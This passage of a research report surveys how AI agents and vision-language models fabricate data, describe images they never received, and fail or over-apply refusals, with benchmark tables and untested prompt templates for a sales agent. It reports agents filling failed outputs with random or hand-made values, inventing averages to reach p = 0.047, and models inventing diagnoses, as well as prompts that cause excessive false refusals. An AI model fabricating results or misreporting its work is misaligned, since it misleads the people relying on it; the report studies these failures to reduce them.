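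The published results cover only the 97 ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often agents passed this test. An automatic check for fabrication flagged 34 cases in the ordinary tasks, all of them false alarms, so Peng and colleagues left the check out of their findings. Simple scripts may therefore be unreliable for measuring fabrication.

### Synthetic stand-ins for missing data

An agent that can write code can also make up the data it lacks. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents in the earth sciences, describes agents that filled variables with random numbers after a download failed. The variables had names like those of real model output, so later code would treat the numbers as genuine. The paper also reports invented tables that cited real datasets as their source.

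In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running on MiniMax-M3 had to combine the results of earlier studies. One source gave the numbers it needed only in images, which its web tool could not read, and the tool declined to estimate them. The agent then wrote code that made up averages from a few remarks in the text and an assumed starting value. The agent pooled these averages with real results and reported an effect with a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

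The agent described this step as a reconstruction in its code comments, which is more honest than presenting random numbers under a real name. But a p-value measures uncertainty in observed data, and here it gave false precision to numbers nobody had measured.

An agent can also mistake an error for data. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a GPT-5 agent asked to analyze an online file whose address returned a "not found" error. The agent tried a cached copy but received a web page. It read the page's code as a table, counted the rows and missing values, and saved it under the original file's name. A later step that checked only whether the file existed would not have caught the mistake.

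Sometimes the input is available but the agent's own code fails. In *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, some agents hit errors or slow simulations and then filled the output files with fixed values or hand-fitted curves. The files had the required format, so the made-up data was hard to detect from the output alone. *PRBench* suggests that the agents gradually lost track of the original instructions during long tasks. If so, a ban on made-up data at the top of a long prompt may have less effect by the time the agent needs it.

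Estimates of how often agents fabricate results vary widely. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* calls fabricated results rare in its tests. The 80% figure also includes invalid results, which aren't necessarily made up, and the two studies used different agents and tasks.

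*YouRA* (2026) compared three systems that write research papers, using two automated analyzers to check whether each paper used real data. Both analyzers agreed that 27 of 30 papers by YouRA, the researchers' own system, used real data, compared with 17 of 30 by AI Scientist V2 and 11 of 30 by MLR-Agent. The remaining papers may still have been honest, since a study can use simulated data and say so. But the large differences suggest that the design of the system matters as well as the model.

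*From FAIR to AWARE* describes a system that bans synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its source must return an explicit error naming what is missing. The agent can then report that error to the user, whereas it might try to fill in an empty result. A program also blocks code that passes off random numbers as model output.

For the sales agent, the instructions for files could look like this (nobody has tested this wording):

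```
WHEN YOU ANALYZE FILES
Before each calculation, check the rows and columns it uses for:
- blank cells
- two columns with the same heading
- records that give different values for the same fact
- rows marked as totals, samples or simulated data
Leave out the marked rows. If an average has a few blank cells, leave
them out and say how many.
If any other problem could change the answer, do not choose a value
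yourself. Name the file and the column or record, and ask which is right.
Give the results that do not depend on it.
Never create data to replace something you could not read. If your code
fails, report the error. Do not write the results by hand.
Stopping for one of these reasons counts as completing the task.
```

With these rules, the agent should report that East missed its target by 8,000, say that West's August target is blank, and ask for it. The last line needs the most careful testing because GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded so differently to permission to stop.

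## Files and images that never reached the model

When the sales agent opens a spreadsheet with Python, a missing file causes an error, but an image attached to a message can go missing without one. The software around the model converts the image to data and puts it in the same request as the user's text. If that step fails and the software sends the text anyway, the request still goes through, because a message with only text is valid.

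Suppose an employee photographs a printed sheet of sales targets, attaches the photo and asks, "Did we meet the August target on this sheet?" The phone loses its connection during the upload, so the model receives only the question. It replies that the sheet shows a target of 140,000 and that August orders exceeded it. The photo appears in the employee's chat window, so the employee has no reason to suspect that the model never received it.

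The "yes" could be correct, since the company may well have met its target. But the model never received a sheet, so its description of what the sheet shows is fabricated, even if the number is right.

### Confident descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this behavior the mirage effect. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwritten notes and license plates, and sent them to models with no images and no system prompt. If a question could make sense without an image, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty.

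The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas license plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A user who saw both answers would notice the problem, but most users ask only one model.

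### Wording that makes mirages more common

Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a type of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction assumes that the model has visual evidence, although it sounds like a safeguard against fabrication. A developer who tells an agent to rely only on the attached document similarly assumes that the agent has received it.

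A false attachment count had a similar effect. The models noticed missing images more often in their public chat apps than through the API, which suggests the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" seemed to disable those safeguards, and sharply raised the mirage rate through the API as well. Some software adds a line like this automatically. If it counts the files the user selected rather than those in the final request, the line will be false whenever an upload fails.

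In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with blank or wrong images. Instructing the model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

### Invented diagnoses

To see what models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

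The prompt probably contributed to this, because it referred to one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which implies there is something to diagnose. The experiment also tested only one model, so it doesn't show how often patients would get false alarms in ordinary use.

In the main test, GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray it had never received, stating that there was no acute abnormality. A patient whose upload failed might take that as a reason not to see a doctor.

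### Telling the model that the image is missing

Developers may not notice from accuracy scores that images aren't arriving, because accuracy can drop less than expected, as these results for GPT-5.1 on three multiple-choice benchmarks show. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% |
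| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% |

Across four models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without images. Random guessing would get 20–25% of questions right. Asadi and colleagues also say that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them, but by their own counts Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MedXpertQA-MM, where it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them.

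Much of the accuracy that models achieve without images comes from clues in the questions. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

They then added a sentence to GPT-5.1's system prompt that disclosed the missing image ("the image has been removed for this question") and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without this sentence in 23, better with it in 5 and equally well in 2.

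Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model told that the image is missing reasons more cautiously from the text of the question. They also conclude that a model that isn't told behaves as if it had an image and picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark, but this is a guess because they didn't examine the model's internal activity. Even when GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing, the system prompt still contained an instruction to answer from it, and this contradiction may have lowered the model's accuracy.

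The lower score is no loss for an agent, since none of these answers were based on visual evidence. The result supports stating in the prompt when an attachment is missing, but it doesn't show that the model would then refuse, because the test prompt required it to choose an answer.

### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a similar test from 2025. The company removed the images from CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

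That is far below the rates in *Mirage*, which also tested GPT-5. The questions differed, and the prompts may explain much of the gap. CharXiv's own prompts include an instruction to reply "not applicable" if a question is unanswerable. If OpenAI kept that instruction, GPT-5 had permission to refuse, whereas the main *Mirage* test gave no instructions.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model on 500 prompts that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.6.

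A second set of 500 prompts required tools that the model didn't have, such as a database connection. Mythos Preview avoided fabrication in 84.8% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 26.0%. Earlier models often wrote both a fake tool call and a fake result. For a question about a sales database, such a model would invent the rows as well as the answer.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. The finding comes from a broad automated audit in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge scores the behavior. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they don't show how often Mythos 5.1 would describe a missing attachment.

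### Details that a chart doesn't show

An image can also reach the model but lack the information the user wants. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,062 questions about scientific charts, of which 823 were unanswerable. Some of these were about a missing detail, such as a year outside the chart's range. Others started from a false premise or had nothing to do with the chart. The prompt contained only the chart and the question. The table shows how often some of the models responded correctly.

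| Model | Answerable | Missing detail | False premise | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 53% | 50% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51% | 70% | 19% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 31% | 17% | 23% |
| o4-mini | 67% | 12% | 2% | 12% |

Asking a question unrelated to the chart is like uploading the wrong file, and GPT-5 handled fewer than a quarter of these questions correctly. More reasoning didn't help much. At its high setting, GPT-5 scored 29% on missing details and 21% on unrelated questions. Oddly, o4-mini rarely recognized questions that a chart didn't answer, even though it had written them with corrections from human reviewers.

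The researchers deliberately left out any instruction about unanswerable questions. To show why, they tested two small models on CharXiv's unanswerable questions with and without such an instruction. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 1.4 to 76.0 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 18.0 to 56.6.

Wang and colleagues argue that such instructions make models abstain too readily. Their comparison shows that one sentence can greatly increase refusals, even in small models, but it can't show that models abstain too readily because it contains no answerable questions. The evidence is also narrow, because CharXiv has only 19 distinct unanswerable questions, repeated across different charts.

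### Why training produces mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to how models learn to use images. In training, a model receives an image V and a question Q and has to predict the answer A. The training loss measures how badly it predicts. Compared with the best possible model, the best model that ignores every image has an extra loss of

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier to choose clarifying questions. The formula measures how much information the image adds beyond the question.

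Suppose the training data contain many X-rays with the question "Is there a fracture?" and the image always determines the answer. If half of the answers are yes, ignoring the image adds 1 bit per question to the average loss. If 90% are yes, it adds only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are from the questions alone, the less training discourages a model from ignoring images.

The second part of the explanation concerns what the training data leave out. Every question comes with the right image, so the loss never depends on what the model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then averages over the images v that usually accompany such a question:

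p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

In effect, the model answers as if it had received the kind of image that usually comes with such a question. This could explain the invented diagnoses, since medical images often enter training data because they show something noteworthy. This explanation is an assumption, as the researchers didn't observe the averaging directly.

Their experiments do support the point about missing examples. They retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples in which the reply declined to answer whenever the image was blank or wrong. A wrong image could be the same kind as the right one, such as another chest X-ray, or a different kind.

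| Training examples | Mirages: blank image | Mirages: wrong image, same kind | Mirages: wrong image, other kind | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Right images with some unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

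More training on ordinary examples made mirages almost universal. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images barely helped with blank ones, so a model that refuses well in one situation may still fail in another. The failures on blank images were easy to fix without causing false refusals, which appeared only when the researchers also trained the model to reject wrong images.

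### How well the remedy works

The full method, TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the part of the model that connects images to language learns to match each question with its correct image. The second stage trains on the mixture of right, blank and wrong images. Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten open models, some several times with different random seeds, which produced 15 trained versions.

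On 1,000 new questions, the original models produced mirages for 45–88% of the blank and wrong images. After training, the rate was 3–18%. The first stage raised the mirage rate in 14 of the 15 versions when used without the second stage or a separate filter.

False refusals depended heavily on the random seed. Across four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the right image. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, had a mirage rate of 3% but refused 44% of valid questions. Wrong images of the right kind, such as a misfiled X-ray from another patient, also remained a problem, with an average mirage rate of 24% for Qwen.

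The mirage rates are probably too high, both before and after training. When people checked a sample of replies, only about 60% of those the automatic judge had called mirages met the definition. The test also had no condition in which the image was missing, which is the usual result of a failed upload. Of its four conditions, the blank one used black images.

### Detecting a mirage inside the model

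Another approach is to read the model's internal activity while it answers. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two open models, mainly to find out whether a model uses an image it has been given.

The researchers asked each question with and without the image. They labeled the reply given with the image as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and as grounded if the model said without the image that it couldn't tell. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the model's internal activity.

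For Qwen3-VL-32B, one of these probes correctly classified 72% of radiology replies and 61% of replies across three benchmarks, where guessing would score about 50%. A probe that compared a mirage-like reply with a matching grounded one scored 96% and 77%. A deployed agent normally has only one reply to examine, so the first probe's figures are the better guide.

The labels are also imperfect, because a model might read an X-ray correctly and reach the same conclusion it would have guessed without seeing it. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages come in two forms, one in which the model builds a false internal image and one in which it answers from patterns in the text. They leave the causal test to future work.

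Ahmed and colleagues used the released code as a detector. This left a mirage rate of 13%, compared with 6% for a model trained with the second stage of TIDE. The detector also left fewer correct answers, 39% compared with 51%. Both methods require access to the model's weights.

### Confirming the inputs first

Developers without access to the weights can still change the prompt, most obviously by telling the model to list its attachments before it answers. There seems to be no published test of that exact instruction, but Ahmed and colleagues tried two related ones on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One told the model to abstain if the image didn't support an answer, and the other told it to classify whether the image supported the question before answering.

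| Method | Mirages on blank or wrong images | False refusals with the right image |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 45% | 2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7% | 38% |
| Classify support first | 1% | 71% |
| TIDE training (one version) | 6% | 29% |

Both instructions almost eliminated mirages, but they made the model refuse far too often. If 20 of 1,000 requests had a blank or wrong image, the instruction to abstain would prevent about 8 fabricated answers and add about 357 false refusals. Stronger models may do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lost few correct answers when given a strict warning in the document tests described earlier.

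An instruction to list the inputs has another weakness: the model can invent the list. Models in *Mirage* described missing images in the same detail as real ones, so a description of the target sheet wouldn't prove that the photo had arrived. A more reliable list would come from the software that assembles the request, as in this example (nobody has tested this wording):

```
ATTACHMENTS
Files included in this request: {file_count}
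Names and types: {file_list}
If the user refers to a file that is not listed, say that it did not
arrive and ask for it again. Do not describe it or guess its contents.
If a listed file is blank, unreadable or clearly about something else,
say so.
Answer any part of the question that does not depend on the file.
```

The software should fill in both placeholders after uploads have finished, using the files in the final request. A count taken from the upload form would repeat the false "Number of attachments: 1". An unfilled placeholder would be as bad, since the model would get a reference to files but no information about them. The rule about unrelated files needs testing with valid images, because Qwen's false refusals occurred with those.

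If the count is zero, the agent should tell the employee that the photo of the target sheet didn't arrive and ask for it again. It can also report the total for August orders, which is in the database.

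## Why models answer when they have been told to refuse

Software can tell a model that a photo didn't arrive. But in many of the experiments described so far, the model already had enough information to determine that a question was unanswerable, and it had often been told to refuse such questions. It may have failed to detect the problem, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Training may have rewarded guesses more than admissions of ignorance, which could lead to either failure.

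If the sales agent fails to detect that negative amounts aren't returns, a developer could help by improving the list of checks. Another check would add little if the agent writes in its reasoning that no column records returns but still reports a return rate.

The results so far support both explanations. In PremiseSQL, models usually withheld SQL once they had called a question invalid, so the hard part seemed to be noticing the flaw. But some agents that operate phones clicked even after mentioning a conflict in their reasoning.

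### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. One problem became "How many bolts in total does it take?" The reasoning model s1.1 treated this as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

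The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The best average refusal recall was 71%. Some models were almost perfect on questions that nobody can answer, but recall was close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 scored 66%, 64% and 68%, so size made almost no difference.

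The more lasting result comes from two pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with extra training in reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | Refusal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The average fall of 24% that the paper reports is in percentage points (20 for one pair and 28 for the other). The models lost 30% and 39% of their original correct refusals.

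Part of the drop may have come from the test itself, because the researchers' software ended the reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer", which may have prompted a definite answer. Reasoning training doesn't always cause such a drop. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, about the same as most of the ordinary models, and FeasiGen's newer results were mixed.

The scores are approximate too. The judge was a small model that agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time, and its prompt included the label showing whether each question called for a refusal. It was told not to rely on that label, but the label could still have inflated the models' scores.

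### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

In one AbstentionBench problem, a ladder slides down a wall, and the model has to find how fast the top is moving when it is three meters above the ground. The researchers had deleted the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that information was missing. It then tried different lengths, worked backward from the multiple-choice options and chose one.

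Expressions of doubt in s1.1's reasoning are weak evidence that it noticed a particular flaw in a question and answered anyway, because they appear on almost every question. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more doubt on unanswerable questions, but it also found more on answerable ones, partly because s1.1 had learned to write "Wait" and question its own work.

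Letting a model reason longer didn't make it better at refusing. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its refusal recall stayed about the same on one set of math problems and fell on another.

They also tried a longer system prompt, adapted from earlier work. It told the model to "respond 'I don't know'" rather than guess if there was too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. The model was to choose a multiple-choice option only if the question was well specified.

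This prompt raised recall for ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, though the paper charts the gains without giving exact figures. The researchers call the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. The prompt ends by reminding the model that "first and foremost, you are a helpful assistant", which may have weakened the instructions before it.

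### Signs of an unspoken refusal

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct evidence that models notice when a problem can't be solved. They tested five small open reasoning models on math problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt told the models to add no assumptions and, if a problem lacked information, to reply "I don't know" and give a reason.

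On the 284 unsolvable problems in the main test, the models refused between 17% and 54% of the time. Many of the failures were unfinished responses rather than wrong answers. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, invented missing details and answered 28% of the problems, but on 55% it was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit. The researchers call this "cognitive fixation". In one case, the model kept returning to a mathematical operation the problem never defined.

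Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an answer, to find out whether the models had already recognized that the problem was unsolvable. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. The researchers also asked the model to explain why the problem was unsolvable, and it often gave the right reason. But that request reveals that the problem is unsolvable, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model had noticed by itself.

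A second test used the models' internal activity. For each token of the reasoning, a simple classifier computed

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the activity in one layer, θ is a set of weights learned from 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging these probabilities over the reasoning so far gives an estimate of whether the problem is unsolvable. By the end of the reasoning, this estimate was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The classifier also worked on a second collection of math problems, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

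The classifier shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the model's answer. Some of the signal may also come from the reasoning text, since a model that has just written "the problem lacks information" will probably have different internal activity from one that hasn't. The evidence therefore does not fully support the word "Knowingly" in the paper's title.

### Acting on the signal

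The proposed remedy is for the software to check, after each stretch of reasoning, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the problem is unsolvable. If the estimate passes a threshold (0.6 in the main test), the software inserts a warning that information may be missing and an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if the solution depends on anything undefined. The software can also end the reasoning early.

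| Model | Refused unsolvable problems, before → after | Solved solvable problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of correct answers. It is also better evidence than the classifier alone, because it shows that a well-timed reminder can turn many of the failures into refusals. The original prompt already allowed the models to refuse.

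Stopping R1-Distill-Qwen-7B early without reminding it that it may refuse raised refusals from 21% to 44%, but it also raised the share of answers that made up the missing fact from 25% to 35%. An agent that reaches its search limit should therefore get that reminder along with the order to stop.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the classifier. It interrupts the reasoning, asks the model for an answer and inserts the warning if the answer is "I don't know". With this version, Qwen3-14B refused 74% of the unsolvable problems, almost as many as with the classifier, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused only 42%. This version doesn't need access to the model's internal activity, but it still needs software that can interrupt the model while it reasons.

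### Why a guess can pay

If a model can detect a problem and still answers, training may have taught it to favor answering over refusing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to give a date only "if you know". It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

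They trace such errors first to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers reviewed, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess therefore scores higher on average than a refusal whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

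Their solution is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The designer chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than refusing if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold.

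At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The paper gives it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Refuse |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only what a test rewards, not what a particular model learned from it. It also applies most directly to questions that have an answer. A made-up return rate can't be right, so guessing one gains nothing. The argument can explain the sales agent's error only if a habit of guessing learned on answerable questions carries over to unanswerable ones.

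AbstentionBench offers a partial test by measuring refusal recall after each training stage of Tülu 3, an open family of models. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify.

| Training stage | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 43% | 57% |
| Training on preferred replies | 53% | 67% |
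| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |

Recall fell in the last stage, as the theory predicts, but only by one or two points. The earlier stages had larger effects and mostly raised it. On questions with missing context, however, the 8B model's recall dropped sharply during fine-tuning on example conversations. The researchers suggest that those conversations included too few such questions. This cause is different from rewarding guesses, and it may matter more for an agent that often lacks data.

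### What a penalty does to a ranking

*TrustSQL* shows how much the scoring method can change which database system looks best. Half of its test questions can't be answered with SQL on the database provided. A system earns 1 point for correct SQL or for refusing an unanswerable question, and 0 for refusing an answerable one. It loses c points for any other SQL. The table shows how systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scored on questions about flights, with 100 as the maximum.

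| System | No penalty | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every question | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Write SQL, with examples of questions to refuse | 73.4 | −190.2 |
| Screen the question, then write SQL | 88.9 | −2.5 |
| Screen the question, write SQL, then check the SQL | 54.5 | 51.4 |

Screening the question and then writing SQL scores very well when there is no penalty for returning SQL that should have been withheld. With a penalty of 10, it scores worse than refusing every question, because about 9% of its responses were such errors. Adding a check of the finished SQL cut these errors to about 0.3%, but the system then answered only 9% of the answerable questions correctly, and few employees would keep using a sales agent that cautious.

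By the formula above, a penalty of 10 corresponds to a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. The real threshold in this benchmark is slightly higher because refusing can also earn a point. At this penalty, only two results across four collections of questions beat the score for refusing everything. One came from a system that wrote a single correct query and refused every other question.

These models date from 2024, but one of the errors is still typical. When asked for the average "attendance capacity" of shows, a system averaged the attendance column and returned 1,326.4, although the database didn't record capacity.

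Tests of factual knowledge can penalize guesses too. *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from six fields. It rewards accuracy and penalizes bad guesses, so always guessing is not a safe way to raise a score.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

If models guess because they treat a wrong answer as no worse than abstaining, telling them how much worse it is should help. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below t and said that abstaining would earn t points. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, so the break-even probability was t, as it is with the penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers.

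In half the conditions, the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions that the models refused.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Naming the refusal reply affected refusal rates far more than raising the threshold, which had almost no effect. Without the line naming the reply, refusals fell slightly as the threshold rose. Some models refused a question at one threshold and then answered it at a stricter one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. The high refusal rates also meant losing correct answers. At t = 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 7B refused 483 of the 500 questions, although its best guess would have been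 right on about 155 of them.

Inaccurate confidence estimates can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models a possible answer and the probability that it was correct. With a stated probability of 70%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 but abstain at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Some models also used their own assessment of the answer alongside the stated probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the failure to apply the rule.

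Larger models respond more to a threshold, but not reliably. Moon cites a 2026 case study by Kalai's team in which four frontier models refused more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by refusing every question.

The wording can also decide whether a threshold works. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective version in the main experiment, so a developer's first attempt may work less well than those results suggest.

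Simply permitting models to abstain may work better than giving them a numerical threshold. At t = 0.75, Moon's models refused 20% of the questions with the threshold alone, but 55% with a line that permitted abstaining and mentioned no threshold. A line asking for a short reply reduced refusals to 9%.

Training didn't remove this sensitivity to wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised this to more than 90%. After training on four thresholds, the answer rate fell as the threshold rose, as it should, but adding the same sentence still undid the refusals.

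These results favor giving the sales template a named refusal status and plain permission to refuse, rather than a confidence percentage. They are also a reason to retest the template after any change to the prompt, even one that seems to affect only style.

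## Checks enforced by code instead of by instruction

A single line about reply length can change how a model responds to a refusal instruction, whereas a program applies the same rule every time. The search limit described earlier, for example, worked for every model only when software enforced it. A program can also decide whether to send an answer, while the model still interprets the question.

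### A field check on the return-rate query

The sales template already tells the model to match each needed fact to a column. To let code check this step, the developer can have the model return the matches as JSON before it writes any SQL. For "Return rate by region in Q3", it might return this:

```
[
  {"fact": "region of each order", "column": "orders.region"},
  {"fact": "date of each order", "column": "orders.order_date"},
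  {"fact": "whether the customer returned the order",
   "column": "orders.returned"}
]
```

Code then does the rest:

1. It reads the real column names from the database.
2. It looks up each column on the model's list. The first two exist, but orders.returned does not.
3. It blocks the SQL tool for this question.
4. It fills in a fixed reply: "I can't answer this because the database does not record whether the customer returned the order."

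Because code writes the refusal, the model can't add an estimated return rate to it. PassiveQA's coded reasons for refusing work similarly. The code should also reject any SQL that uses a column the model didn't list, because the model could list one column and query another.

Having the model first list the columns it needs resembles using the separate planner that greatly reduced missed refusals when tools were missing, except that here code compares the list with the columns that exist. The check adds one short model call and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But it only tests whether columns exist, so it can't detect conflicting records inside them.

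A code check can also cause false refusals. If the model lists the average order amount as required data, the check fails because no column holds it, even though the agent can calculate it from orders.amount. The model therefore has to list the recorded facts that go into a calculation, not the result.

### When the model names the wrong column

The main weakness is that the model still chooses which columns the question needs. If it lists orders.amount as the column that shows returns, the check passes because that column exists. The agent then counts negative amounts as returns, just as it would have without the check.

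Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative case in which even a careful reader of the schema would choose the wrong column. A user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. Counting the rows whose location column names the state gives 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state only in the first part of each site's ID.

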